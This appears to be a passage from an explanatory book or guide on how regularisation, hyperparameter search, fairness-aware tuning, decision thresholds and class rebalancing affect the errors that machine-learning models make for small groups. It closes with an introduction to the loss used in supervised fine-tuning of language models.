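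Larger models did not reliably treat groups more equally. Tan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures, without training them for the tasks. When LLaVA 1.6 grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, but the average gap between groups widened from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points. When Gemma 3 grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 75.8% and the gap narrowed from 10.5 to 3.2 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

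### A penalty that shrinks small groups

Penalising large parameters is the most common form of regularisation, which means stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. If the penalty is the sum of the parameters' squares, statisticians call the method ridge regression, and its effect on a small group is easy to calculate.

Suppose n patients have a rare disease, and each stays in hospital some number of days longer or shorter than the model would otherwise predict. Call these differences d₁ to dₙ. The model has one parameter, b, for the effect of the disease, and training chooses b to minimise

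(d₁ − b)² + … + (dₙ − b)² + λ · b²

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

b = n / (n + λ) × (average of d₁ to dₙ)

With a penalty λ of 20, the model keeps 20/(20 + 20), or half, of the measured difference for a group of 20 patients. If these patients stay six days longer than others on average, the model adds only three days to their predicted stay. For a group of 2,000 patients with the same six-day difference, it keeps 2,000/(2,000 + 20), or about 99%, and adds 5.94 days. A hospital that used the model to plan beds would therefore badly underestimate how many the smaller group needs.

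The formula holds for squared error when a yes-or-no feature marks membership of the group and the rest of the model stays the same. If the 20 patients also share another feature, such as a ward, that feature's parameter can make up part of the difference lost to the penalty. The formula adds the penalty to the total loss, so if a program averages the loss over all training examples, as in the general formula for training, λ has to be divided by the number of examples to get the same effect. The arithmetic is more complicated in logistic regression and neural networks, but a penalty still tends to shrink effects most when few cases support them.

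Shrinking can reduce error, because an average over 20 people is partly luck. If individual stays vary around their group's mean with variance σ², and true group effects vary around zero with variance τ², the penalty that minimises the expected error is σ²/τ². With a standard deviation of 9 days for individuals and 2 days for groups, the penalty is 81/4, or about 20. Doctors can estimate the typical size of a group effect without understanding ridge regression. If they know that diseases of this kind usually change a stay by about 6 days, the penalty falls to 81/36, or 2.25, and the small group keeps 90% of its difference.

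A program usually picks the λ with the lowest average error on the tuning set. If 1% of the patients in that set have the rare disease, even a large reduction in their prediction error barely changes the average. The program could therefore choose a λ that works well for the other patients but poorly for this group, without anyone having decided to neglect them.

### Training for the group with the worst results

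A team can instead train the model to improve on the group where it performs worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) calculate the average loss within each group and minimise the highest one, a method they call group DRO. They found that it works only with the right regularisation.

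One of the datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The other tasks were to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men, and to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The table gives test accuracy for the group on which the model did worst.

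| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Blond hair | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Blond hair | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

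With the usual settings, the networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including the rare ones. The loss was then close to zero in every group, which left worst-group training with almost nothing to improve, although it still helped on Waterbirds. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network can't fit every example, and ordinary training leaves the errors where they add least to the average loss. In the worst Waterbirds group, ordinary training with the strong penalty classified only 35.7% of the training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training.

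The same penalty therefore helped the rare group under one training objective and hurt it under the other. A team that watched only average accuracy would hardly have noticed the harm, because on Waterbirds the penalty cut ordinary training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% but its average accuracy only from 97.3% to 95.7%. Worst-group training with early stopping also lowered average accuracy only slightly, by about 1 to 3 points.

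Sagawa and colleagues used penalties far outside the normal range, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for the celebrity photographs. This may be why Tan and colleagues found that weight decay mattered little. A stronger penalty did not help on the sentence task, where the worst group's accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

The method needs a group label for every training example, and somebody has to know in advance which groups matter. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is another hyperparameter, because accuracy on small groups is usually lower on new data than in training. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C set too high, the model did better on rare groups at the expense of common ones.

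More recent evidence is less favourable. Tan and colleagues found that many specialised methods, including group DRO, did not reliably beat an ordinary model with well-chosen hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy on the harder background only from 84.2% to 84.5%. This measure combines both kinds of bird and so can hide poor results for waterbirds on land, but a score that accounts for the kind of bird also barely improved. The two studies also chose settings differently. Tan and colleagues compared accuracy on the two backgrounds, while Sagawa and colleagues, in their broadest comparison, stopped training when the worst of four groups did best. A team interested in group DRO should therefore tune an ordinary model well first, then check whether the method improves on it.

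### How teams search for good values

An engineer can set hyperparameters by hand, starting from values that worked in earlier projects. Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Random search draws the combinations at random and usually does better, because often only one or two settings matter much. With nine trials to tune the learning rate and one other setting, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, while random search tests nine. If 5% of all combinations are good enough, 60 random trials have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

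Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a second model that predicts the tuning score from the hyperparameters, then tries a combination whose predicted score is good or whose prediction is uncertain. This reduces the number of trials needed, which helps when each one takes a lot of computation.

Hyperband saves computing time by dropping poor hyperparameter combinations early. In one version, described in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), it trains 81 combinations on about 1.2% of the data each. It keeps the best 27 and trains them on 3.7%, then 9 on 11%, 3 on 33% and the last one on all of it. It also runs shorter searches that start with fewer combinations and more data, in case good combinations do poorly on small samples. Cruz and colleagues estimate that Hyperband can test about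 six times as many combinations as random search on the same budget.

This saving can harm small groups. If a training set includes 200 people with an unusual condition, a 1.2% sample contains two or three of them. That may be too few to show that a combination works well for them before the program discards it.

All these methods, and the AI agents that some teams now use instead, search for settings that score well on the tuning set. None can determine whether the score measures the right thing. Experts therefore influence the model more by choosing the tuning cases, their labels and the metric than by choosing the search method.

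### Tuning against better labels

A project at Google shows that a small, carefully labelled tuning set can be useful. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, built a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, on a five-point scale from none to the most severe form. Their training set had 1,665,151 images with ordinary grades from screening centres and eye doctors. For tuning, three retina specialists graded 3,737 other images, about 0.22% of the number in the training set, and adjudicated their disagreements.

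The researchers used the tuning set to choose the learning rate, the network's design and the image resolution. Resolution mattered because the earliest sign of the disease is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less at 299 by 299 pixels, but it fills about seven at 779 by 779, which makes it easier for the network to detect.

The benefit of higher image resolution depended on the reference standard. Krause and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For finding mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the standard was adjudicated grades. The gain was under 1% when the standard was the majority vote of the same three specialists before discussion. A team that tuned against majority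 grades might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the computing time.

The difference probably arose because the specialists changed their minds about some images. In the test set, they finally graded 125 images as mild disease, 58 of which they had graded as healthy by majority vote. If a better model finds the microaneurysm in one of those 58 images, it is marked wrong under the majority grades but right under the adjudicated ones. The confidence intervals were also narrower with adjudicated grades, which made it easier to tell a real improvement from chance.

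For moderate or worse disease, the advantage of adjudicated grades disappears if resolution alone changes:

| Reference standard | Original model | Same model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Higher resolution added 0.026 with majority grades and 0.018 with adjudicated grades. Moderate disease often involves larger signs, such as bleeding, which doctors are less likely to overlook, so there may have been fewer errors for better labels to correct.

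The final model also had a newer network design, more training data, a more detailed grading output and an average over ten separately trained networks. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with significantly improving performance, but they did not report running the same search with ordinary grades for tuning. Their results show that better labels can reveal an improvement that ordinary labels hide, though not how much of the final model's quality came from adjudication.

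Even so, the approach suits a team with little expert time. Three specialists could not have discussed 1.6 million images. The team used the specialists' grades to choose which version of the network to keep, and the training labels only had to be good enough for the network to learn from.

### Adding fairness to the search

Changing the metric can redirect a hyperparameter search without any new labels. Cruz and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained models with about 10,000 combinations of settings on each of three datasets. Models that performed about equally well varied widely in fairness, so a team could often pick a fairer one with little loss in performance. In an earlier paper, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues found a model on a standard dataset that scored 44.8% higher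 on fairness than the most accurate one and was only 0.8% less accurate.

Their main test used more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting fewer than 5% of honest applicants. Cruz and colleagues defined fairness as the lowest rejection rate for honest applicants in any age group divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means that honest people of all ages face the same risk of rejection. The search then maximised

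α · (share of fraud caught) + (1 − α) · (fairness ratio)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The table gives average results on test data.

| Search method | What the search rewarded | Fraud caught | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | Fraud caught only | 68.4% | 0.352 |
| Hyperband | Both, with equal weight | 52.6% | 0.813 |
| Hyperband | Both, with an automatic weight | 64.0% | 0.742 |
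| Random search | Fraud caught only | 68.1% | 0.450 |
| Random search | Both, with equal weight | 62.6% | 0.686 |

In the headline result, Hyperband with the automatic weight scored 111% higher on fairness than Hyperband searching for fraud alone (0.742 against 0.352), while the share of fraud caught fell by 6%. If the bank rejected 6% of honest applicants in the worst-treated age group, it would reject about 2% in the best-treated group with the fraud-only model and 4.5% with the fairer one. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the fairer models would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month but miss 36.0% of the fraud instead of 31.6%.

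To judge whether that is a good exchange, the bank has to decide how much each measure matters, because percentage changes in two different things can't be compared directly. The weight α makes that decision explicit. On these figures, the bank should prefer the fairer model unless it sets α above about 0.9, which means valuing a percentage point of fraud caught nine times as much as 0.01 on the fairness ratio. Cruz and colleagues suggest that an organisation could work out its weight from what it would pay to avoid one wrongful rejection, or show the decision-makers the full range of trade-offs and let them choose.

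Their automatic weight skips that step. It sets α to 0.5 plus half the difference between the average fairness and the average performance of the models tried so far. If the average fairness ratio is 0.2 and the average share of fraud caught is 0.4, α is 0.4, and the search gives fairness more weight than performance. This helps the search explore, but the weight depends on how high the models score on each measure, not on how much a wrongful rejection harms someone.

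Cruz and colleagues also use the word "hyperparameter" broadly. Their search could choose among five model types and change the share of fraud cases in the training data. Teams sometimes also search over class weights, which make one kind of mistake count for more during training. The 111% gain therefore shows what a wide search can achieve when it rewards fairness, but it is little evidence of what changing a learning rate or a penalty alone can do.

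Later studies suggest that such large gains are not always possible with such small drawbacks. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) examined training that adds random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. Choosing hyperparameters for the noisy training generally gave higher accuracy and more reliable results than reusing those chosen for ordinary training. Searching for hyperparameters that served both accuracy and fairness seemed to offer limited further improvement. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a grid search over models that predict whether someone will be rearrested. The closer a model came to selecting the same share of people from each group, the less accurate it was.

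These results are compatible. A team that has searched only for accuracy may have missed models that are much fairer and almost as accurate, and it can find them by searching again. Once it has found them, it can gain more fairness only by giving up some accuracy.

### What tuning cannot repair

The criminal justice models lost accuracy at predicting recorded arrests. If police watch one group more closely, as in the example of the two districts, a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime. The search can't separate these two kinds of loss, because every score it uses is calculated from the arrest records.

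The same goes for any wrong target, such as the cost of care. Tuning can help if a hospital has better labels for some patients. It could train candidate models on everyone's costs, then choose the one that best identifies the sickest among a few thousand patients whose illnesses doctors have assessed. This would work best if the candidates used different features, since leaving some out can improve a cost model's choices. But every candidate would still have learned from costs, and tuning can't help if none ranks sick patients well.

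### Fitting the tuning set by luck

A long search can also pick a model that happens to suit the tuning set, so that its score there overstates its accuracy on new data. Suppose 100 models are all truly 80% accurate, and a team scores them on 200 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the top scorer will appear about 87% accurate by luck. With 20,000 cases, it would appear about 80.7% accurate.

The more serious problem is that a team can choose a worse model than one it already had. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning. It is measured as the final model's error on new data minus the lowest such error among all the models that led the search at some point. Researchers had known of the risk for decades, but evidence from real data was mixed. A 2019 study of public machine-learning competitions found little sign of substantial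 overfitting, even though entrants repeatedly scored their models on the same data.

Schneider and colleagues re-analysed search records from seven earlier studies. They set aside the 38.5% of searches in which tuning brought practically no improvement. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings the program had tried. Overtuning rates varied a lot between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of all searches in two others.

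Overtuning was most common with small datasets. In one group of experiments, using 5,000 cases instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, with other factors equal. Repeated cross-validation cut the odds by more than a third. In cross-validation, a program divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. Repeated cross-validation runs the whole process several times with new divisions and averages the scores, which makes a lucky result less likely.

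Fairness measures can be especially unreliable because they often depend on few people. If a tuning set contains 100 honest older applicants and a model wrongly rejects 5% of such people overall, it could easily reject 3 or 7 of these 100. A program that compares thousands of models will therefore tend to find one that looks fair by chance. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) warns that measuring a fairness gap repeatedly on the same data can bias the estimate, and its experiments use additional datasets for tuning.

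In Tan and colleagues' results, gains on the tuning data did not always carry over to new data. Retraining only the last layer of a network gave higher accuracy than the ordinary model for both groups on all seven tuning sets, but on only two of the seven test sets. Randomly altering the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, improved results for both groups on all seven tuning sets and all seven test sets. In the bank's much larger dataset, fairness ratios were slightly higher on the test data than on the tuning data, so luck in tuning is unlikely to explain the gain there.

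### Searches that support opposite conclusions

People also use hyperparameter searches to decide which of two methods is better, and the range of values they try can determine the answer. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers on small photographs. When they tried various learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain gradient descent was more accurate than Adam. When they also varied a small constant in Adam's formula that limits how far it adapts its steps, the difference almost disappeared. Statistical tests did not guard against this problem, because they measure random variation within a search and don't account for values that nobody tried.

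Cooper and colleagues propose accepting a conclusion only if no search within a stated computing budget could have supported the opposite one. This protects against contradictory conclusions but doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is true. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the warning and recommends that researchers explain how they chose the ranges they searched.

According to Tan and colleagues, the problem persists in fairness research, where some papers claim the best results so far without tuning the methods they compare. A company selling a model could do the same. If it tunes its standard model for weeks but tries a fairer one only with default settings, it can honestly report that fairness greatly reduces accuracy. A city considering the purchase should ask which settings the company tried for each model, how much computing time it spent on each, and which cases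 and labels it used to pick the winner.

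## How are the costs of different mistakes built into a model's decisions?

Even a well-tuned model only produces scores, so someone still has to choose the decision threshold. A false positive sends inspectors to a safe building and wastes the city's afternoon, while a false negative leads them to skip a dangerous one, and tenants may be hurt. Most software treats the two mistakes as equally bad unless someone changes the settings. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best one for the task.

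### The cost rule

Suppose a building has a probability p of being dangerous. Let c_FN be the cost of missing a dangerous building and c_FP the cost of a needless inspection. Skipping the building has an expected cost of p · c_FN, and inspecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP. Inspecting is at least as good when the second number is no larger than the first, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

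*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a more general form. If a missed case costs nine times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the city should inspect a building even if it is 90% likely to be safe. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so experts don't have to put a price on an injury. For the same reason, a model that screens for eye disease may run at a high-sensitivity setting, which misses fewer sick people but refers more healthy ones.

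Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is at least a little over 2%.

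Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 5 when a borrower defaults. It should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6, or 17%. If its experts count the profit from a good borrower both as a benefit of approving the loan and as a cost of refusing it, they count it twice, and the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%.

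The rule works only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the buildings with a score of 0.1 are dangerous. If only 5% are, inspectors who use a threshold of 0.1 will visit buildings whose risk is too low to justify the visit.

### Putting the costs into training

A team can instead build the costs into training with class weights, which multiply the loss on every positive example by a number w. If a group of buildings has identical features and a true probability p, a well-fitted model will give them the score

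s = w · p / (w · p + 1 − p)

With a weight of w = 9, a true probability of 5% becomes a score of 0.32, 10% becomes 0.50, and 20% becomes 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 on these weighted scores therefore selects the same buildings as a threshold of 0.1 on ordinary scores, but the weighted scores are no longer probabilities. An engineer who knows the weight can convert a score s back to a probability with s / (s + w · (1 − s)).

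Changing the mix of examples has a similar effect. Elkan proves that a team should multiply the number of negative examples by 1/9 to make a cutoff of 0.5 match a true probability of 0.1. It can do this by weighting the negative examples or by deleting eight out of nine. Duplicating the positive examples produces the same ratio. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows the converse, that the right class weights reproduce the effect of any change in how common each class is.

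The match is exact only if the model can fit the true probabilities. A model that is too simple to do so must make errors somewhere, and class weights affect where, so the two methods may select different buildings. Elkan finds that changing the mix of positive and negative cases has little effect on how standard programs grow a decision tree but strongly affects how they prune it. If positive cases are rare, pruning can leave a tree that classifies every case as negative.

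Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. This also lets a city change its threshold after a serious fire without retraining the model. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) defends weighting, arguing that thresholds chosen after training are often unstable, whereas 0.5 often suits a weighted model. This objection is fair for thresholds that a team tunes on a small dataset, but a threshold calculated from a cost ratio doesn't depend on the data.

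### What rebalancing does to medical risk estimates

Doctors often tell patients their estimated risk, so a distorted probability can mislead them even if the threshold selects the right patients. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20% had cancer. The researchers trained logistic regression models on the original data and on three versions with equal numbers of cancerous and benign cases, made by deleting benign cases, duplicating cancerous ones, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between real ones.

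All the models ranked the women about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.19. The models trained on balanced data also overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly four, so a woman with a 20% risk would have received an estimate of about 50%.

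In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with several types of model. Balancing barely changed the AUC, and most changes were for the worse. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, generally rose. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, deleting healthy people from the training data raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038. Ranking clearly improved in only one case, a model predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where deleting training examples raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

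Those two studies changed the mix of cases and did not test class weights. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested weights directly in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their models estimated which of 442,067 Americans had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack; 5.7% had. With balanced class weights, the predicted risks were wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. When they refitted two of the models without weights, their error fell to 0.3 points or less.

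Teams can often repair this damage by recalibrating, or using held-out cases to translate each score into the observed frequency. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced every model's average error to 0.5 points or less this way. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that one recalibration step restored models built from many decision trees to about their original calibration.

Recalibration was less successful in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024). In all 18 simulated scenarios, models trained without balancing had equal or better calibration than models trained with it, and recalibration did not always fix the balanced models. This may be because the study's recalibration method shifted every score's odds by the same factor, while the methods in the other two studies can also stretch or bend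 the scores. Even when recalibration works, balancing seldom improves the ranking, so a team that wants reliable probabilities has little reason to use it.

### When the budget sets the threshold

The cost rule assumes that the city can inspect every building above the threshold. Suppose 2,500 buildings have at least a 10% chance of being dangerous, but the city can afford only 1,000 inspections a year. As in San José, the city then inspects the riskiest buildings first, and the last one it can inspect sets the threshold. If the 1,000th building has a 25% chance of being dangerous, the city is acting as though missing a dangerous building were only three times as bad as a needless inspection. If experts consider it nine times as bad, the other 1,500 buildings are also worth inspecting, which is a reason to hire more inspectors.

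With a fixed number of inspections and the same costs for every building, only the ranking matters, so a class weight that leaves the order unchanged has no effect on which buildings get a visit. If costs differ, the probabilities matter too. Suppose a block of 10 flats has a 50% chance of being dangerous and a block of 40 has a 10% chance. The expected number of flats in danger is 5 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first should get priority. A class weight of 9 would turn the probabilities into scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the number of flats gives 9 and 20, which would wrongly put the second block first.

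Unlike a city, which can rank its buildings once a year, a hospital has to decide as patients arrive. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a provider selects the two highest-ranked patients each day to prevent return visits to an emergency department. With a daily quota, a provider may take low-risk patients on a quiet day and turn away much sicker ones on a busy day.

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate how much of a model's benefit remains when a hospital has, for instance, only three free intensive-care beds. The limit reduces the benefit and changes the best way to allocate the beds. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it regains some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then costs more.

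### Asking experts what mistakes cost

It is easier to ask doctors at what level of risk they would want a biopsy than to ask how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, which few could answer. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.80/0.20 = 4.

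A team can check a doctor's treatment threshold by asking how many needless operations the doctor would accept to treat one patient who has the disease. An answer of nine implies a threshold of 10%. If the doctor also gave 20% as the lowest risk worth treating, the two answers conflict, and the team should discuss them with the doctor before using either.

Experts may only be able to give a range for how much worse one mistake is than another. For syphilis, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats a missed case as 10 to 100 times worse than unnecessary treatment, so the threshold could be from about 1% to 9%. Patients also differ in how much they fear surgery or a late diagnosis. A surgeon knows how often an operation causes complications, but that doesn't determine how much a particular patient should mind them. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that clinical staff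 should be able to choose a threshold that fits the patient's values and the health system, which they can do only if the model's probabilities are reliable.

### Testing a model over a range of costs

Decision-curve analysis shows whether a model is useful across the whole range of plausible costs. For each threshold t, it calculates

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t)

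where n is the number of cases. The last fraction is the cost of a false positive relative to a missed case, so at a threshold of 0.1, nine needless inspections cancel out one dangerous building found. The analyst compares the model with inspecting everything and with inspecting nothing, which has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings are dangerous and a calibrated model produces the results below. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 buildings.

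| Threshold | Dangerous buildings found | Needless inspections | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of inspecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96 | 700 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| 0.05 | 85 | 330 | 67.6 | 52.6 |
| 0.10 | 70 | 130 | 55.6 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 33 | 27 | 21.4 | −285.7 |

A threshold of 0.02 implies that a missed building is 49 times as bad as a needless inspection, and at that ratio the city might as well inspect every building. If the ratio is nine, the model is very useful. Officials who disagree about whether the ratio should be 5 or 15 can still agree to use the model, because throughout that range it beats both inspecting every building and inspecting none. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the graph's axes "benefit" and "preference" to make this easier to see.

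Decision-curve analysis also reveals harm that the AUC misses. In the ovarian cancer study, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 or higher, so using them would have been worse than treating nobody. Yet according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, the method is still the exception in that field, and for most published models there is no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

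### Why fairness measures conflict

Net benefit adds up mistakes across everyone, so it doesn't show which group bears them. Three common measures do: precision (the share of flags that are right), the miss rate (the share of real cases missed) and the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases flagged). As with Amsterdam's model, they usually can't all be equal across groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why, by linking them through the base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive:

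false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) · (1 − precision) / precision · (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 10%. In the first group, it finds 210 of the 300 positive cases. A precision of 0.6 means it flags 350 people in total, so it wrongly flags 140 of the 700 negatives, or 20%. In the second group, it finds 70 of the 100 positive cases and flags about 117 people, so it wrongly flags about 47 of the 900 negatives, or about 5%. A person who is actually negative is therefore about four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

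The team can equalise a different pair of measures, but the third will then differ. The table shows three combinations that satisfy the formula.

| What the team equalises | What differs | Group with 30% base rate | Group with 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (60%) and miss rate (30%) | False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False-positive rate (12%) and miss rate (30%) | Precision | 71% | 39% |
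| Precision (60%) and false-positive rate (5%) | Miss rate | 82.5% | 32.5% |

Moving a threshold changes the three measures but not the base rates. If all three measures were equal in both groups, the base rates would also have to be equal under the formula. The only exception, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), is a model that predicts perfectly.

COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is the best-known case. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper (2016) found that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly similar rates. The published analysis found that false-positive and miss rates both differed between the groups across the range of high-risk cut-offs. Both findings can be true of the same score.

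### Possible responses

Better predictions can reduce the conflict. If the model in the example had a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1 in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 4.3% and 1.1%, a gap of about 3 percentage points instead of 15. Until someone finds such a model, the policy owner has to decide which measure matters most. A high miss rate may be the worst outcome in a programme that offers help, while the false-positive rate may deserve more weight if the model triggers investigations.

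Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise the chosen measure across groups. In the heart-attack study, a single threshold caught 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Over five runs, separate thresholds for men and women cut the average gap in the share caught from 12.8 percentage points to 1.3. The gap in false-positive rates almost disappeared, but the gap in precision grew from 3.8 to 7.0 points, as expected from the formula. When the researchers removed the direct influence of sex from one model, a 4.3-point gap remained because other features partly stood in for sex.

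The law may forbid separate thresholds for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But a single cut-off can also cause legal trouble if it has a disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than another. A common warning sign is a selection rate below 80% of another group's, and *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turns this ratio into a formal test for classifiers. An employer whose single cut-off fails the 80% test therefore cannot legally fix the problem by giving each group its own cut-off. Rules differ by field and country. Medicine, for example, has long used different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests.

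One can also argue for giving up equal error rates and applying the cost rule to everyone. If a missed dangerous building is nine times as bad as a needless inspection in every district, a threshold of 0.1 everywhere keeps the total cost lowest. Suppose the city raised the threshold to 0.2 in one district to reduce its false-positive rate. Inspectors would then skip a building there with a 15% chance of being dangerous but visit one elsewhere with a 10% chance, which would be hard to justify to the tenants of the skipped building.

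This argument is strong when the probabilities are right and the costs are equal. It is weaker if the model learned from a biased target, because a group's high base rate may then partly reflect how closely officials watched it. Costs can also differ between families. A wrongful welfare investigation that delays a payment does more harm to a family without savings, so the cost rule would justify a higher threshold for such families. Even with accurate costs, the rule minimises total harm without regard to who suffers it. A city that objects to one group bearing most of the needless investigations therefore has to accept a higher total cost to prevent it.

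## Do expert-written examples steer language models in the same way?

Experts can also steer a language model with labelled examples, but each label is a piece of text, such as the reply a nurse would want a frightened patient to get. Training still lowers a loss, and label quality still matters. The results are harder to predict than with a model that predicts a risk score, because examples on one subject can change a language model's answers on subjects the examples don't mention.

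### When the label is a whole answer

Before experts write any examples, a company trains the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labellers because any word in a text can serve as input or as label, as *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) points out. The resulting model continues text fluently but isn't yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with the answers it should give. For a prompt x and an answer y made of T tokens, the loss is

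ℓ(x, y) = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

Each P is the probability the model assigns to the expert's next token, given the prompt and the expert's answer so far. Suppose someone asks whether they can go scuba diving without training, and the expert answers "No, take a course first". If each word is one token and the model assigns the five words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the loss is 3.28, about half of which comes from "No". Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make all five words more likely.

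The formula gives every word the same weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose the meaning of a 100-word answer about a drug depends on the word "not". Raising the probability of the other 99 words from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the loss by 9.4, while raising the probability of "not" from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it by only 2.2. A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning the expert's tone and layout while still getting the medical point wrong.

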